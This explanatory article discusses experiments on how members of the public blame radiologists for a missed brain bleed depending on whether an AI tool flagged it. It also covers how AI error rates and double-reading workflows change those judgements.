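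Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed. In the brain case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged less harshly when they were given the AI's error rates.

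Error rates matter because an AI that flags almost everything will also flag the scan that ends in a lawsuit. Suppose 20 scans in 1,000 show bleeding, and the AI flags 18 of those along with 98 of the 980 healthy scans. Only 18 of the 116 flagged scans, or about 16%, show bleeding. A juror who sees only the correct flag will think the warning was much stronger than it was.

Ignoring the flag could still be careless even at a 16% chance of bleeding, because a second look at the scan takes little time compared with the harm it might prevent. In the brain case, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

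*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a later experiment by the same research team, with 282 participants and based on the brain case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when the radiologist had read it only once.

A first reading without the AI is a real precaution because it stops the AI from influencing the radiologist's first judgement. It also gives an auditor a record of what the radiologist saw unaided. But in both versions the radiologist had the AI's correct warning and still missed the bleeding, so jurors may be rewarding a careful-looking procedure more than it deserves.

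All these participants were members of the public who read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. Because every participant knew that the patient had come to harm, the experiments measure how an AI's finding changes a verdict, but not how much of the blame comes from hindsight.
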